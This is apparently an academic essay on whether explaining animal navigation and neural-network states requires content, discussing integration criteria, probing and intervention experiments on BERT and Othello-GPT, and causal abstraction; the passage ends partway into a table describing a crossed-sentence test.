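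Knoll argues that calling the walkers' shared state *X*, without mentioning north, would leave out its content. Content brings correctness conditions, which let us predict which other states will affect the belief and in which direction. The compass changes the belief because the two can't both be true, whereas the star is consistent with the belief and leaves it unchanged.

The weakest point is the claim about computational role. Knoll allows that part of a state's role might be the same in everyone who has it. Mary may believe that John is a bachelor and Susan may deny it, but in both of them the state for "bachelor" is linked to the states for "unmarried" and "man". If every important state had such a constant core, an investigator could type it by that core and would not need content. The states for "unmarried" and "man" would need typing too, but an investigator might type all of them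 together by the pattern they form. Whether people share such patterns is an empirical question.

Whether we need to appeal to content to classify a trained network's internal states may depend on what we compare. Within one model, the weights are the same for every prompt, so a pattern of activations may well have a constant role, which would be enough to classify it. Two models trained separately have different weights, so researchers who want a generalisation that covers both have a better case for appealing to content.

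### The displaced honeybees

Knoll thinks that honeybees, unlike his idealised desert ant, navigate in a way that requires content. He relies on an experiment that Randolf Menzel and colleagues published in 2005. The bees had several days to learn the surroundings of their hive, and then flew back and forth between the hive and a feeder. As a bee was about to leave the feeder, the researchers caught it, carried it in a dark box to another part of the area it had explored, and released it with a transponder so they could follow it by radar.

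According to *The Waggle Dance as an Intended Flight*, a released bee first flew the course that would have taken it home from the feeder, as if it had not been moved. A displaced ant does much the same. The bee then flew around searching. Finally, it flew straight for several hundred metres, either to the hive or to the feeder and then the hive, although it could see neither from where it began this last flight.

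Knoll argues that because the researchers chose the release points arbitrarily, most bees had probably never flown home from there and could not have stored a view of the place together with directions home. Each release point gives the bees different stimuli, which they presumably process in different ways, yet nearly all of them get home. He proposes that they share a state about the hive and its location. A bee starts out believing that it is still where the researchers caught it, and changes course when what it sees conflicts with this belief.

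The search flights weaken this argument. A bee headed home only from a place it reached after leaving the release point, and which it may have known. Knoll's own snapshot ant also wanders until it finds a familiar view. *No Need for a Cognitive Map* describes the search as a series of widening loops that end at a "homing point". Menzel's group thinks the bee consults a map of the area there to work out its course. The paper's model, which has a decentralised memory and no such map, can also account for the flights.

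Researchers have usually treated a new shortcut between two familiar places as the definitive sign of a map. *Vector-based navigation in desert ants* shows why that is unsafe. In this study, ants walked in channels from which they could see no familiar landmarks, and they still took new direct routes between known feeding places, using only their path integration. Subtraction is enough for this. If feeder *A* is 40 steps east of the nest and feeder *B* is 30 steps north of it, the way from *A* to *B* is

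$$\mathbf{b} - \mathbf{a} = (0, 30) - (40, 0) = (-40, 30)$$

which is 50 steps to the north-west. Patel, Roberts and colleagues (2024), in *Parallel vector memories in the brain of a bee as foundation*, found that walking bumblebees can keep several such vectors in long-term memory and recall them at a familiar place. They describe the existence of maps in insects as highly contentious, though they also regard these abilities as what a map built from vectors would require.

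Menzel (2023), in *Navigation and dance communication in honeybees*, continues to defend a richer landscape memory, in which remembered views form a network of places. The best evidence for integration comes from experiments on the waggle dance, with which a bee tells others where food is. *Navigation outside of the box* reports that a bee that has followed a dance can combine the location it learned there with a feeding place it knows from experience, and sometimes takes a shortcut between them. Information from two quite different sources then affects one flight. But the dance conveys a direction and a distance, so subtracting vectors might explain these shortcuts too.

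Knowing whether bees have maps would not settle whether explaining their flights requires content. A bee could have a map that only a short list of cues can update, or a store of separate vectors that almost any evidence can correct. The displacement experiment changed where the bee was and therefore what it saw, but it didn't introduce new kinds of evidence. To test for isotropic revision, an experimenter would have to find out whether bees can learn to correct their course from cues that no bee has used before. In *Systematicity and intentional realism in honeybee navigation*, Tetzlaff and Rey (2009) instead connect whether animals really have contentful states to whether their minds use representations with recombinable parts, which is closer to Evans's constraint than to isotropy.

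### Representation without open revision

If integration were necessary for content, early vision would have no content, because hardly anything a person knows can influence it. Many neuroscientists would reject that conclusion. Some cells in V1, the first visual area of the cortex, respond to edges at a particular angle. They respond to only a narrow range of stimuli, but their output is useful for almost everything a sighted person does. Someone who can see the edges of a table can put a cup on it or push it against a door to keep out an intruder. Rupert (2018) uses this case in *Representation and mental representation* to argue that such detectors are more than switches that trigger a response.

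Rupert holds that a detector becomes a mental representation when it meets three conditions. It must contribute to intelligent behaviour as part of a larger cognitive architecture, it must do so partly by tracking the thing the behaviour is directed at, and its role must depend on distinctively cognitive processes, such as learning from error. These conditions don't require that the person's other knowledge be able to revise the detector's state. If Rupert is right, wide use can help to make a state a representation even when the state lacks the other half of cognitive integration, openness to most evidence.

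Knoll claims only that isotropic revision is sufficient for an explanation to need content, so this doesn't refute him. But he doubts that content helps when the inputs form a fixed list, and he tests this on an imaginary creature with 13 ways of detecting blackbirds, including the sight of something black, certain smells and the downdraught from a wing. Any of them makes it pounce. Saying that the creature pounces when it represents a blackbird is shorter than listing all 13 stimuli, but Knoll thinks it is just as short to call any state that these stimuli produce an *H*-state. If a panther's growl stops the creature from pouncing, we add the growl to the list.

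Rupert's paper offers material for a reply. Suppose a unit in someone's brain becomes active when her acquaintance John appears and leads her to say "Hi, John". One day she says it to Tom, a stranger. We could describe the unit as representing *John or Tom*, which fits everything it has done so far. Rupert compares this to overfitting, in which a statistical model fits the data it was built on but fails on new data. The list of 13 stimuli escapes this criticism only because Knoll stipulates that it is complete. A biologist studying a real creature would know only the cues she had tried, and the hypothesis that the creature responds to blackbirds would help her choose what to try next. Egan could accept all this and still call such content a gloss.

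### Finite creatures and idealised competence

People can't respond to infinitely many kinds of evidence either, so a sceptic could say that each of us also has a very long list and no need for content. Knoll answers that we should consider a system's idealised competence, which is what it could do without accidental limits such as a short memory or a lapse of attention. Someone who knows how to add has the competence to add numbers so long that she would die before finishing. The forest walker may overlook a clue because she is tired, but the clue could still have changed her mind. By contrast, Knoll takes the ant's indifference to missing food as a limit on its competence.

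This answer needs a principle for separating competence from performance, or an investigator could idealise the blackbird creature into one that uses any evidence at all. We could reasonably say that a system's failure to use some kind of evidence is a limit of performance if more time, more memory or a reminder would fix it, and a lack of competence if we would have to build a new connection. Learning complicates this, because brains build new connections all the time. Perhaps we should credit an animal with the competence to use any evidence it could learn to use by its ordinary means.

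Openness to influence is also not enough by itself. The temperature of a computer's processor depends on every running program, and when it gets too high every program slows down. The temperature is about as widely connected as a state can be, but nobody would call the programs' effects on it evidence. The influences must make sense as evidence for something, as a compass reading does when it changes the walker's belief about north. This requirement threatens to make the criterion circular, since we can't call an influence evidence until we have some idea of what the state represents. An investigator can avoid the circle by first guessing what the state represents, then working out which inputs would be evidence for and against that content, and checking whether those inputs change the state in the right direction.

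### Integration does not choose the content

Even if the state passes, it may be unclear what it is about. A compass points to magnetic north, while the North Star is very nearly above the geographic pole. In some places the two directions differ by 20 degrees or more. If the walker trusts the compass when it conflicts with the star, that is some reason to think her belief is about magnetic north. If she corrects the compass by the star, her belief is probably about geographic north. Where the directions coincide, we can't tell from her revisions which one she has in mind.

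The pattern of revision can be quite precise when rival contents predict different changes. Knoll imagines a woman who wants the dessert your mother made but doesn't know that it is Turkish delight. If she hears that there is Turkish delight in the fridge, she will not go there. If she wrongly thinks your mother made the brownies on the counter, she will take a brownie. We would predict her behaviour badly if we said only that she wants Turkish delight, even though that is what would satisfy her.

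For a language model, it is hard to decide whether a state represents the world or what people believe about it, and integration often can't help. If every text about the misplaced island depends on the atlas, a state for the island's believed position and a state for its real position would be open to the same evidence and useful for the same tasks. Without something like the sailors' voyage times, the state could be as well integrated as any human belief, and that still wouldn't settle which position it represents.

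Integration is therefore most useful as evidence of representation. If a state is well integrated, any list of its inputs is likely to be incomplete and a fixed response is likely to describe its effects poorly, so attributing content to it will probably be useful. A poorly integrated state might still represent something, but anyone who claims this needs another argument, for instance from the state's history or from what it contributes to the rest of the system.

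### Measuring how far mechanisms work together

Unlike these philosophers, Rupert (2019) offers a number in *What Is a Cognitive System?*, though for a somewhat different purpose. He wants to determine which mechanisms belong to a single cognitive system, and in particular whether tools such as notebooks and phones can be parts of a person's mind.

His measure starts from all the mechanisms that have contributed to a person's intelligent behaviour. For each kind of behaviour, we take every group of two or more mechanisms, divide the group into two parts, and ask how likely one part is to contribute given that the other does:

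$$P(\text{part } A \text{ contributes} \mid \text{part } B \text{ contributes})$$

We rank these probabilities and look for a natural gap between the high and low ones. Then we count how often each mechanism appears in the groups above the gap. Rupert expects a second gap between mechanisms that appear often and those that appear rarely, and the frequent ones make up the cognitive system.

One of his examples is avoiding obstacles. Suppose a mechanism for controlling movement contributes on 100 walks, and one for detecting edges contributes on 80 of them, because the other 20 walks are through a familiar room in the dark. The probability of movement control given edge detection is 80/80, or 1, and the probability of edge detection given movement control is 80/100, or 0.8. With four mechanisms there are already 50 such probabilities for this one behaviour, as Rupert calculates. For *n* mechanisms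 the number is

$$3^n - 2^{n+1} + 1$$

which comes to about 3.5 billion for 20 mechanisms. The measure is a definition of integration that an investigator could only estimate from samples.

The philosopher Andy Clark objected that the integration criterion would give the wrong result if the mind consisted of modules that hardly interact. Rupert replied that mechanisms can contribute together without interacting, just as two people can reliably give to the same charities without having met. For example, vision and speech could be completely isolated from each other and still contribute together whenever someone talks about what she is looking at.

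The reply saves the measure but shows how it differs from cognitive integration in the sense that matters to Knoll. If two mechanisms can score highly without interacting, a high score doesn't show that either can revise the other's states. The measure can still be used to determine where a system ends, which is useful for assistants that combine a language model with tools. A calculator that an assistant uses only for sums would appear in few groups across its tasks and would probably count as an external tool. A file of notes might belong to the system if the assistant relied on it in nearly everything it did. Rupert (2021) later based a theory of the cognitive self on the same measure.

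Within the language model, the measure needs an adjustment. Almost every component of a standard transformer runs on every token, so if running counted as contributing, almost every probability would be 1. A component should count as contributing only if changing its output would change the model's answer by more than a chosen amount.

### Understanding as export

Neuroscientists have recently proposed that understanding language requires something like integration. The brain has a network of regions, mostly in the left hemisphere, that responds to speech and writing but not to arithmetic or music. In *What Does It Mean to Understand Language?*, Casto, Fedorenko and colleagues (2026) argue that this language system achieves only a shallow understanding, based on how people use words. In their view, to understand a sentence deeply, the brain has to export information from the language system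 to other systems, which build models of minds, objects and places or simulate what things look and feel like.

They point out that the language system responds as strongly to "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" as to a sensible sentence about walking a dog, so it seems not to check sentences against knowledge of the world. Severe damage to the language system can also leave people's other thinking intact. The clearest evidence of export comes from thinking about other minds. A region near the junction of the right temporal and parietal lobes becomes active when people read about what a character believes, even without being asked about it. It also becomes active when they watch silent films that require thinking about mental states.

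The evidence for other systems is much weaker, and Casto and colleagues acknowledge that some studies have found no export. They ask future studies to locate each region separately in every participant, to choose regions with a known and specific function, and to show that language activates the region above its resting level. Even studies that met these conditions would not prove that someone had understood, because a reader can try to picture a scene and fail. Researchers also don't agree on how to measure depth of understanding from behaviour, which they would need to do to show that the hypothesis was wrong.

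Export corresponds to the "use" half of cognitive integration. Use by other systems might matter to content because those systems can respond to things other than language. For example, the brain region that responds to a story about a mistaken belief also responds to a silent film about one. In a model trained only on text, whatever receives the exported information has also learned only from text. Casto and colleagues regard early models such as GPT-2 as the clearest examples of shallow understanding, but note that some later text-only models have developed separate components for language and for other kinds of thinking. Export inside such a model would make its states more widely used without giving them a new connection to the world.

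### What integration would mean in a language model

The prompts that produce a given pattern in a language model always form a finite list. Llama-2, for example, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and reads up to 4,096 at a time, which allows roughly 10<sup>18,453</sup> full-length prompts. Whether an explanation needs content depends on whether anyone can state a generalisation about the inputs that is much shorter than the list and also holds for new prompts. The existence of a finite list does not by itself make content unnecessary. If it did, no explanation of a language model would need content, and neither would explanations of people, since the eye and the ear also have a finite number of receptors.

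Suppose a pattern appears when a text describes someone travelling north. An investigator might first propose that it appears whenever the prompt contains the word "north". This rule misses prompts in which the traveller has the sunset on her left, and it wrongly includes prompts in which she turns her back on the north gate. The investigator can add conditions about sunsets, gates, moss and compass needles. If a few additions are enough, the pattern has a proximal type and needs no content. If every revised rule has further exceptions while "the traveller is heading north" still predicts the pattern, the first step of Knoll's procedure has failed. Training a second network to predict the pattern from the tokens might not help, because that network might succeed by computing the traveller's heading, which would bring us no closer to a rule about tokens.

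The shared residual stream makes it tempting to assume that a transformer's states are integrated. In the terms of Casto and colleagues, adding to the stream is more like broadcasting information to every possible destination than like routing it to one. But a component uses only part of what it receives. Suppose a state adds an amount *a* to the stream *h* in the direction *u*, and a component reads the stream through a list of weights *w*. Ignoring the rescaling that models usually apply first, the component receives

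$$w \cdot (h + a\,u) = w \cdot h + a\,(w \cdot u)$$

If *w* · *u* is zero, the state does not affect this component, however large *a* is. A state could be available to every later layer even if only one of them used it, for only one purpose. Such a state would resemble the linguist's stored rule more than her beliefs.

Revision also works differently from revision in a brain. In most language models, each position can draw only on earlier positions, so later text can't change the activations at a token the model has already processed. If a story says that a woman is walking north and mentions 50 words later that the moss is on her left, which suggests a different heading, the activations at the word "north" stay the same. A revised heading can appear only at later positions. An investigator has to find it there and check whether the model's answers depend on it or on the old heading, which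 later layers can still retrieve through attention.

Such a revision normally lasts only as long as the prompt. If someone tells a model that a new survey places the island 300 kilometres further west, its answers about the voyage, the climate and the nearest port may all change. The weights stay the same, so without stored notes the model will use the atlas position again in the next conversation. A claim that the model's state for the island can be revised should therefore specify whether it concerns the activations during one conversation or the weights that remain afterwards.

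## Showing that a network state carries information and is used

An investigator has to find a state in the network and show that later processing uses it before asking how many processes use it or what evidence can revise it. Philosophers could skip this step with their imaginary ants and robots because they decided what went on inside them. A trained network requires experiments, and Harding (2023) explains what those experiments have to show in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*.

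One of her examples is BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. Suppose researchers train it to judge whether sentences are grammatical, and it wrongly rejects "John danced waltzes across the room". One possible explanation is that BERT represented "waltzes" as a verb. To test this, we need to know what it would mean for BERT to represent a word as a verb, and how we could detect it.

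### Harding's three conditions

Harding divides a model in two at a chosen layer. The upstream part turns an input *s* into activations *h*(*s*), and the downstream part turns those activations into an output. The task is a set of inputs and a score that ranks some outputs above others. Her conditions apply to the activations across all the task's inputs, because the activations for a single input carry information only as one of several possible patterns.

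| Condition | What has to be true | Experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Information | The activations carry information about the property | Train a probe to predict the property and test it on new inputs |
| Use | The system uses this information to perform the task | Remove the information and see whether the output gets worse |
| Misrepresentation | The activations can be wrong about the property | Correct them on an input where the system fails and see whether the output improves |

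She took these conditions from theories of content such as Shea's and offers them as building blocks, not as a strict definition of representation.

The information condition has a simple formal version. If *Z* is the property and *L* is the probe's average loss on new inputs, measured in bits, then

$$I(Z;h) = H(Z) - H(Z \mid h) \ge H(Z) - L$$

A probe's average loss can't be lower than the uncertainty that remains once the activations are known, so a low loss guarantees that the activations carry a certain amount of information. If half the words in a test are nouns and half are verbs, *H*(*Z*) is 1 bit, and a probe with a loss of 0.2 bits shows that the activations carry at least 0.8 bits about whether a word is a noun or a verb. Activations can carry information in this sense and still point to the wrong answer on a particular occasion, whereas Dretske's notion of information, as *Does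 ChatGPT Have a Mind?* describes it, rules out misrepresentation.

### Training a probe

To find out whether a layer of BERT carries information about parts of speech, an investigator would go through these steps:

1. Collect sentences in which someone has labelled each word as a noun, a verb and so on.
2. Run BERT on the sentences and record the activations for each word at the chosen layer.
3. Train the probe on some of these words, adjusting its weights so that it gives the right labels more probability.
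4. Test the probe on the remaining words.
5. Repeat the procedure with an untrained copy of the network, and again with meaningless labels.

The probe is usually very small. A linear probe multiplies the activations by a table of weights and converts the results into probabilities. A slightly larger probe has an extra layer, which lets it respond to combinations of features that a linear probe can't.

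The untrained copy has the same design but random weights. Its activations preserve traces of the words, so a probe on the copy can often do better than chance. The relevant result is therefore how much better the probe does on the trained network than on the copy.

In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks to test whether a probe is memorising. The experimenter gives each word a random label and uses the same label wherever that word occurs. Because the labels are random, a probe can learn them only by memorising them. Suppose a large probe gets 97 per cent on parts of speech and 90 per cent on the random labels, while a small one gets 95 and 60. The small probe's result is better evidence about BERT, because the small probe is less able to memorise.

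These controls help with a problem raised in *DirectProbe* (2021). A probe's result depends partly on the type of classifier, how it is trained and its starting weights, so a single accuracy figure reflects the probe as well as the network.

### Why a successful probe proves little

Activations usually preserve nearly everything about the text that produced them. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) uses this fact to argue that, under a mild assumption, a model's activations contain exactly as much information about a linguistic property as the original sentence does. Processing can't add information about the sentence, so

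$$I(Z;h(s)) \le I(Z;s)$$

and the two sides are equal if the sentence can be recovered from the activations. By this measure, BERT's last layer knows no more about nouns and verbs than the printed page. A photograph of a chessboard likewise contains the information about who is winning, but it takes a chess player to work it out. If a powerful probe succeeds, the probe may be the chess player.

The paper concludes that researchers who want to measure information should use the best probe they can find, since limiting its complexity only makes the estimate worse. Harding prefers simple probes for a different reason. She treats them as stand-ins for how later layers might read the activations. If those layers could not do an elaborate calculation, we learn nothing about them from a probe that does. A simple probe can still mislead, because it may read a direction in the activations that no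 later component responds to. Researchers have to change the activations to find out whether any component does.

### Removing or replacing the information

For the use condition, Harding describes an intervention *a* that makes every plausible probe *g* less certain about the property:

$$H\big(g(a(h(s)))\big) > H\big(g(h(s))\big)$$

The system uses the information if removing it makes the output worse in the way we would expect. Suppose a model is given "the man with the children" and assigns "is" a probability of 99 per cent and "are" 1 per cent. If we remove the information about whether the subject is singular or plural, the two words should become about equally likely. If "was" becomes the most likely word instead, the intervention has changed the output without showing that the model used that information.

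The intervention must also leave other information intact, which is difficult because the same activations carry information about many properties. An edit meant to remove the subject's number might also scramble the record of which noun is the subject. One common method trains a linear probe, deletes the directions it uses, trains another probe on what remains, and repeats this until no linear probe succeeds. This can damage information about other properties, and a nonlinear probe may still recover the property researchers meant to remove. Deleting the same number of random directions and comparing the effects is a useful check.

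A more demanding experiment sets the state to a different value instead of erasing it. If we edit the activations so that "man" counts as plural, the model should give "are" a higher probability than "is". This test is more demanding because damage can easily make a model's answers worse but would rarely produce the particular answer that fits the new content.

### Finding states that are wrong

Harding's test for misrepresentation starts with an error, here BERT's rejection of the sentence about the waltzes. We shift BERT's activations until plausible probes give "waltzes" a higher probability of being a noun, leaving the rest unchanged. If BERT then accepts the sentence, this suggests that it had represented "waltzes" as a verb. If it still rejects the sentence, the mistake probably lies elsewhere, or in another layer.

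We can also run the experiment in reverse, by making a correct state wrong and checking that the model behaves as if the false content were true. A popular shortcut is to copy activations from another sentence, which shows what the model would have done if it had been in the same state as for that sentence. Using this as a test of false content assumes that the model got the other sentence right, which it may not have.

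Some philosophers would drop this condition. *Representation in large language models* (2025) argues that representation and misrepresentation don't explain anything on their own, so a test for representation needn't mention misrepresentation, and *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) treats the condition as redundant for belief. A correct state can lead to a bad answer if later layers mishandle it, but the experiment is still worth doing. Rival accounts of a state's content often differ on when the state is wrong, so its errors can show which content it has.

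*Representation in large language models* also objects that Harding makes representation relative to a task that the experimenter chooses. This matters for distal content. If a state puts the misplaced island where the old atlas put it, Harding's test counts the state as wrong when the score rewards true answers, but not when it rewards predicting what people write. Her experiments can't show which score is right, which depends on the arguments about training and function in the earlier sections. She also designed them mainly for properties of the input, such as parts of speech. Williams and colleagues add that other theories of content may suggest experiments that don't start from information.

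### Othello-GPT

The best-known application of these methods predates Harding's paper. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer on the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing discs on a 64-square board. Each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between itself and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs then change colour. A disc can change colour many times, so a list of moves does not directly show what colour each disc is now.

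The network, Othello-GPT, received only such lists, without the rules or any description of the board. Its vocabulary had 60 tokens, one for each square on which a player can place a disc, and it learned to predict the next token. The main training set contained 20 million games of random legal moves. The researchers trained a second network on four fifths of a set of about 140,000 championship games and kept the rest for testing.

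The network trained on the random games ranked an illegal move as most probable only 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 5.17 per cent for the network trained on championship games and 93.29 per cent for an untrained one. To check for memorisation, Li and colleagues picked one of the four possible opening moves and trained another network without any games that began with it. On games it hadn't seen, this network still predicted illegal moves only 0.02 per cent of the time.

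They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. The table gives the lowest probe error for the network trained on random games and the error for the same layer of an untrained network.

| Probe | Trained network | Untrained network |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 20.4% | 27.6% |
| With one extra layer | 1.7% | 26.2% |

Unlike many researchers, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell was not impressed by the larger probe's success. In *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*, she explains that the activations might contain only a compressed list of the moves, from which a nonlinear probe could have learned to work out the board. The comparison with the untrained network partly answers this objection, because the same kind of probe did badly on that network even though it also preserves information about the moves. But training might have led the network to store the moves in a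 form from which a probe could more easily work out the board.

### Editing the board

To find out whether the network used the board state, Li and colleagues changed the colour of one disc in the activations. They adjusted the activations *x* in small steps until the probe reported the board they wanted, *B′*:

$$x' = x - \alpha \frac{\partial L(p(x), B')}{\partial x}$$

Here *p*(*x*) is the board the probe reads, *L* measures how far that board is from *B′*, and *α* is the size of each step. Editing one layer wasn't enough. In one case, the next layer restored the disc's original colour, presumably because it could still use unedited activations from earlier moves. The researchers therefore repeated the edit in each following layer.

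For an edited board with *N* legal moves, they took the network's *N* most probable moves and counted every illegal move in that list and legal move missing from it. They ran 1,000 tests on boards that can occur in a game and 1,000 on boards that no sequence of legal moves can produce.

| Boards | Average errors without an edit | Average errors with the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Possible in a game | 2.68 | 0.12 |
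| Impossible in a game | 2.59 | 0.06 |

The two lists have the same length, so each missing legal move is replaced by an illegal one, which makes two errors. An average of 0.12 errors per test is therefore about six missed moves in 100 tests.

The edited state is wrong about the board that the moves have produced, and the network's predictions follow the edited state, as we would expect if the state had content that could be false. The network also predicts which moves would be legal on impossible boards, which no legal sequence of moves could produce. This is evidence against the objection that the state represents only which moves the players have made.

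Experimenters introduced these errors. Harding's own test would start from the network's natural mistakes and check whether correcting the board state removes them. A network that predicts an illegal move once in 10,000 turns gives few mistakes to test, but the championship network predicts one in about 5% of turns.

### "Mine" and "yours"

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the network labels each disc as belonging to the current player or the opponent, rather than as black or white. The label for a black disc therefore changes with every turn. This is a simpler explanation for the linear probe's failure, which had seemed to show that the network stored the board in a complicated form.

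A little arithmetic shows why this defeated the first probe. Let *m* be 1 if a disc belongs to the current player and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and let *t* be 1 when the current player is black and −1 when the player is white. The disc's colour is then

$$c = m \times t$$

where 1 means black and −1 means white. A linear probe can add *m* and *t* in any proportions, but it can't multiply them. Over a whole game, *m* alone says almost nothing about a disc's colour.

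Nanda and colleagues trained linear probes to classify each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty", and accuracy rose to 99.6 per cent. On the same network, linear probes for black and white reached only 75.0 per cent, and always guessing each square's most common state at that stage of the game gave 61.8 per cent. The 99.6 per cent accuracy is much harder to attribute to the probe. The result made Mitchell rethink her position, and it impressed her even more after she and some collaborators tried and failed to disprove it.

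Editing also became simpler. Nanda and colleagues turned an opponent's disc into the current player's by adding a fixed list of numbers to the residual stream at each layer. This left an average of 0.10 errors, against 2.72 without an edit. They also removed discs from the board, which left an average of 0.02 errors, against 2.73.

Negative results can mislead, because a probe can find only the property the researcher tests for. Colour is the obvious property to a person looking at a board, but the network had to predict legal moves for both players, and whether a move is legal depends on which discs belong to the player making it.

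Nanda and colleagues also found that a network's use of a state can vary between stages of a task. From about halfway through a game, the network often computed the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where the full board became readable, and having few empty squares left may allow this shorter computation. Yet edits to the board state still worked late in the game, with 0.11 errors compared with 1.99 without an edit. The network therefore seems to use the board state at that stage even though it can reach many of the same answers another way. An experiment that only erased the board state might miss this, because the shorter computation could compensate for the loss.

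### Seven models compared

These results are several years old, and Othello-GPT was small even then, with roughly 25 million weights compared with Llama-2-7B's 7 billion. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025), researchers trained seven language models on the game, including GPT-2, BART, T5, Mistral and Qwen2.5. With enough training data, all seven predicted legal next moves almost perfectly.

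The researchers then compared the models' activations. They took what two models computed from the same moves, *F*₁ and *F*₂, and looked for the linear mapping *W* that brought them closest together:

$$W^* = \arg\min_W \lVert WF_1 - F_2 \rVert$$

They scored the match by cosine similarity, which is 100 per cent when two lists of numbers point in the same direction. Scores ranged from 69 to 97 per cent across pairs of models. In some tests the researchers specified which activations came from the same point in a game, and in others the procedure had to infer this. In two examples, the models' internal codes for neighbouring squares were also more alike than their codes for other squares.

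The study shows that good performance on Othello doesn't depend on one network's design. Its evidence about the board is less direct than the earlier experiments', because it compares models with one another instead of with the position of the discs. Two models could align because both keep track of the board, or because both summarise the list of moves in the same way. Landau and Keren note more generally that alignment between models doesn't by itself show what they represent. Applying the board-editing test to all seven models would be more informative.

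### The objection from local rules

In mid-2024 a group of student researchers reported that Othello-GPT works out the board with many local rules. Mitchell describes two of them. One unit in the network seems to follow the rule that if a player has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 become "yours". Another follows the rule that B4 is empty if its token doesn't appear before A4 in the list of moves. Some rules are wrong in some positions, and some contradict each other, but together they nearly always give the right board. The group had published its findings only as a blog post, which as far as Mitchell knew had not been peer reviewed.

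This is a serious objection to the claim that the network has learned the rules of Othello in a compact form. Someone who understands the game could play on a board of 100 squares, but rules about A4 and B4 would not help with the new squares. Mitchell thinks a world model should be abstract, easy to use and causally relevant to the task, and she concludes that experiments have shown only causal relevance for Othello-GPT.

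The objection is much weaker against the claim that the network has a board state and uses it. The local rules describe how the upstream layers produce that state. The editing experiments test what the downstream layers do with it, and their results would be the same whether one general procedure or many local rules had produced it. People also recognise faces, though no one has found a short rule for how they do it. If the rules fail in identifiable positions, they also allow a better test of misrepresentation. An experimenter could look for positions where the rules give the wrong colour for a disc and check whether the network then predicts moves that would be legal if the disc had that colour.

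Othello-GPT can meet Harding's conditions even if Knoll would have no reason to mention content when explaining it. A short program can compute the board from the moves, and adding a given vector to the activations has much the same effect across games. An investigator could therefore classify the network's board states by their computational role, and Knoll's procedure would stop at its second step. Harding and Knoll are asking different questions, since a state might represent the board even if we could explain the network's predictions without saying so.

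We also can't learn much from the game about content beyond the text. The moves and the rules determine the board completely, so the facts can't differ from what the text suggests, as they do with the misplaced island. Another question is whether the network treats different move orders alike when they lead to the same position.

### Places and dates

Gurnee and Tegmark's 2024 probes could predict the locations of places and also dates, such as the year a historical figure died. There was good evidence that the models' internal states carried this information, but much less that the models used the directions found by the probes to answer questions.

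Later work has made even the result about information harder to interpret. The fixed word embeddings that Barenholtz tested are a tougher baseline than an untrained network, which has learned nothing about which words go together. An investigator who wants to know what a language model adds to word statistics should compare the two.

The most relevant experiment on use is by Chen and colleagues, who edited the activations for cities. Pushing cities away from their real coordinates harmed performance. By Harding's standard, this is only moderate evidence of use, since pushing activations a long way in a random direction might have done similar harm. Pushing cities towards their real coordinates slightly improved performance, which is closer to a test of misrepresentation.

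The Othello experiments suggest a more specific test. An experimenter could change the model's state for Lisbon so that a probe places Lisbon east of Madrid, and then ask the model which of the two cities is further west. If the state represents Lisbon's position and the model uses it, the answer should change from Lisbon to Madrid. Answers about Lisbon's football clubs should stay the same, and an equally large random edit should not reverse the answer to the first question. This result would not settle whether the state represents where Lisbon is or where writers believe it is.

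### Matching a network to an algorithm

Editing one state tests one step of an explanation. Causal abstraction, a framework that Atticus Geiger and colleagues developed, extends this kind of test to a whole algorithm. The researcher writes down an algorithm the network might be following, matches each of its variables to part of the network's activations, and checks whether changing a variable has the same effect as changing the matching activations.

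Suppose a network adds three numbers, and someone proposes that it first adds the first two. The proposed algorithm is

$$S = a + b, \qquad \text{output} = S + c$$

Given 1, 2 and 3, the network answers 6. We also run it on 4, 5 and 6, record the activations that are supposed to carry *S*, and copy them into the first run. In the algorithm, *S* is now 9 and *c* is still 3, so the network should answer 12. If the network gives the answer the algorithm predicts for nearly every pair of inputs, the algorithm is a good account of how it adds. If it still answers 6, either other activations carry *S* or the network adds in another way.

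*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) defends causal abstraction as a basis for explaining what a system computes. But the test's result depends on how freely the researcher may match variables to activations. In 2025 Denis Sutter and colleagues proved that, under fairly weak assumptions, almost any network can be mapped to almost any algorithm if the mapping can be arbitrarily complex. They also found mappings that perfectly matched randomly initialised language models to an algorithm for a task the models couldn't perform.

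This is the worry that even a rock computes, applied to neural networks. A complicated mapping from a network to an algorithm can perform all the computation attributed to the network, just as a powerful probe can compute the Othello board instead of reading it from the network's state.

The usual remedy is to allow only simple mappings, such as linear ones. The board edits that Nanda and colleagues made by adding a fixed list of numbers meet this restriction. But Nanda and colleagues also explain how the restriction can mislead. A network that computes the gravitational force between two objects, for example, might have a unit that stores the squared distance between them, which is exactly the quantity the calculation requires. A linear probe for distance would do badly, and a researcher who allowed only linear mappings might conclude that the network had no representation of distance.

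Harding's answer is that a mapping counts only if later layers could plausibly read the activations in that way. Nobody has worked out in general which mappings this allows. In the meantime, a researcher can choose the type of mapping before seeing the results, test it on inputs not used to find it, and run the same search on an untrained network. If the search succeeds there too, the match reflects the mapping rather than what the network has learned.

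## Testing whether a language model's state tracks the situation or the wording

In Othello, many orders of moves lead to the same position, and a network that tracks the board should treat them alike. Similarly, writers can describe one situation in many ways, though a small change of wording can also change the situation described. Investigators can use both facts to test whether a state tracks the words in the prompt or the situation they describe.

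### The crossed design

Suppose a language model reads one of three sentences and then has to say who was seen.

| Name | Sentence | Who was seen | First noun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active | The linguist saw the student | The student | Linguist |
| Passive | The student was seen by the linguist | The student | Student |
| Reversed | The student saw the linguist | The linguist | Student |

The active and passive sentences describe the same event in different words. The active and reversed sentences use the same words for different events. If a state tracks the event, it should be much the same for the active and passive sentences. If it tracks which noun came first, it should be much the same for the passive and reversed ones. With *d* as the distance between two states, averaged over many such trios, a state that tracks the event has

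$$d(\text{active}, \text{passive}) < d(\text{passive}, \text{reversed})$$

The test has to measure the distance between the particular states under study, for instance along the directions a probe uses, because the activations as a whole always carry information about both the words and the event.

The investigator then copies the state from one sentence into another and asks again who was seen.

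| Swap | If the state tracks the event | If the state tracks the first noun |
|---|---|---|
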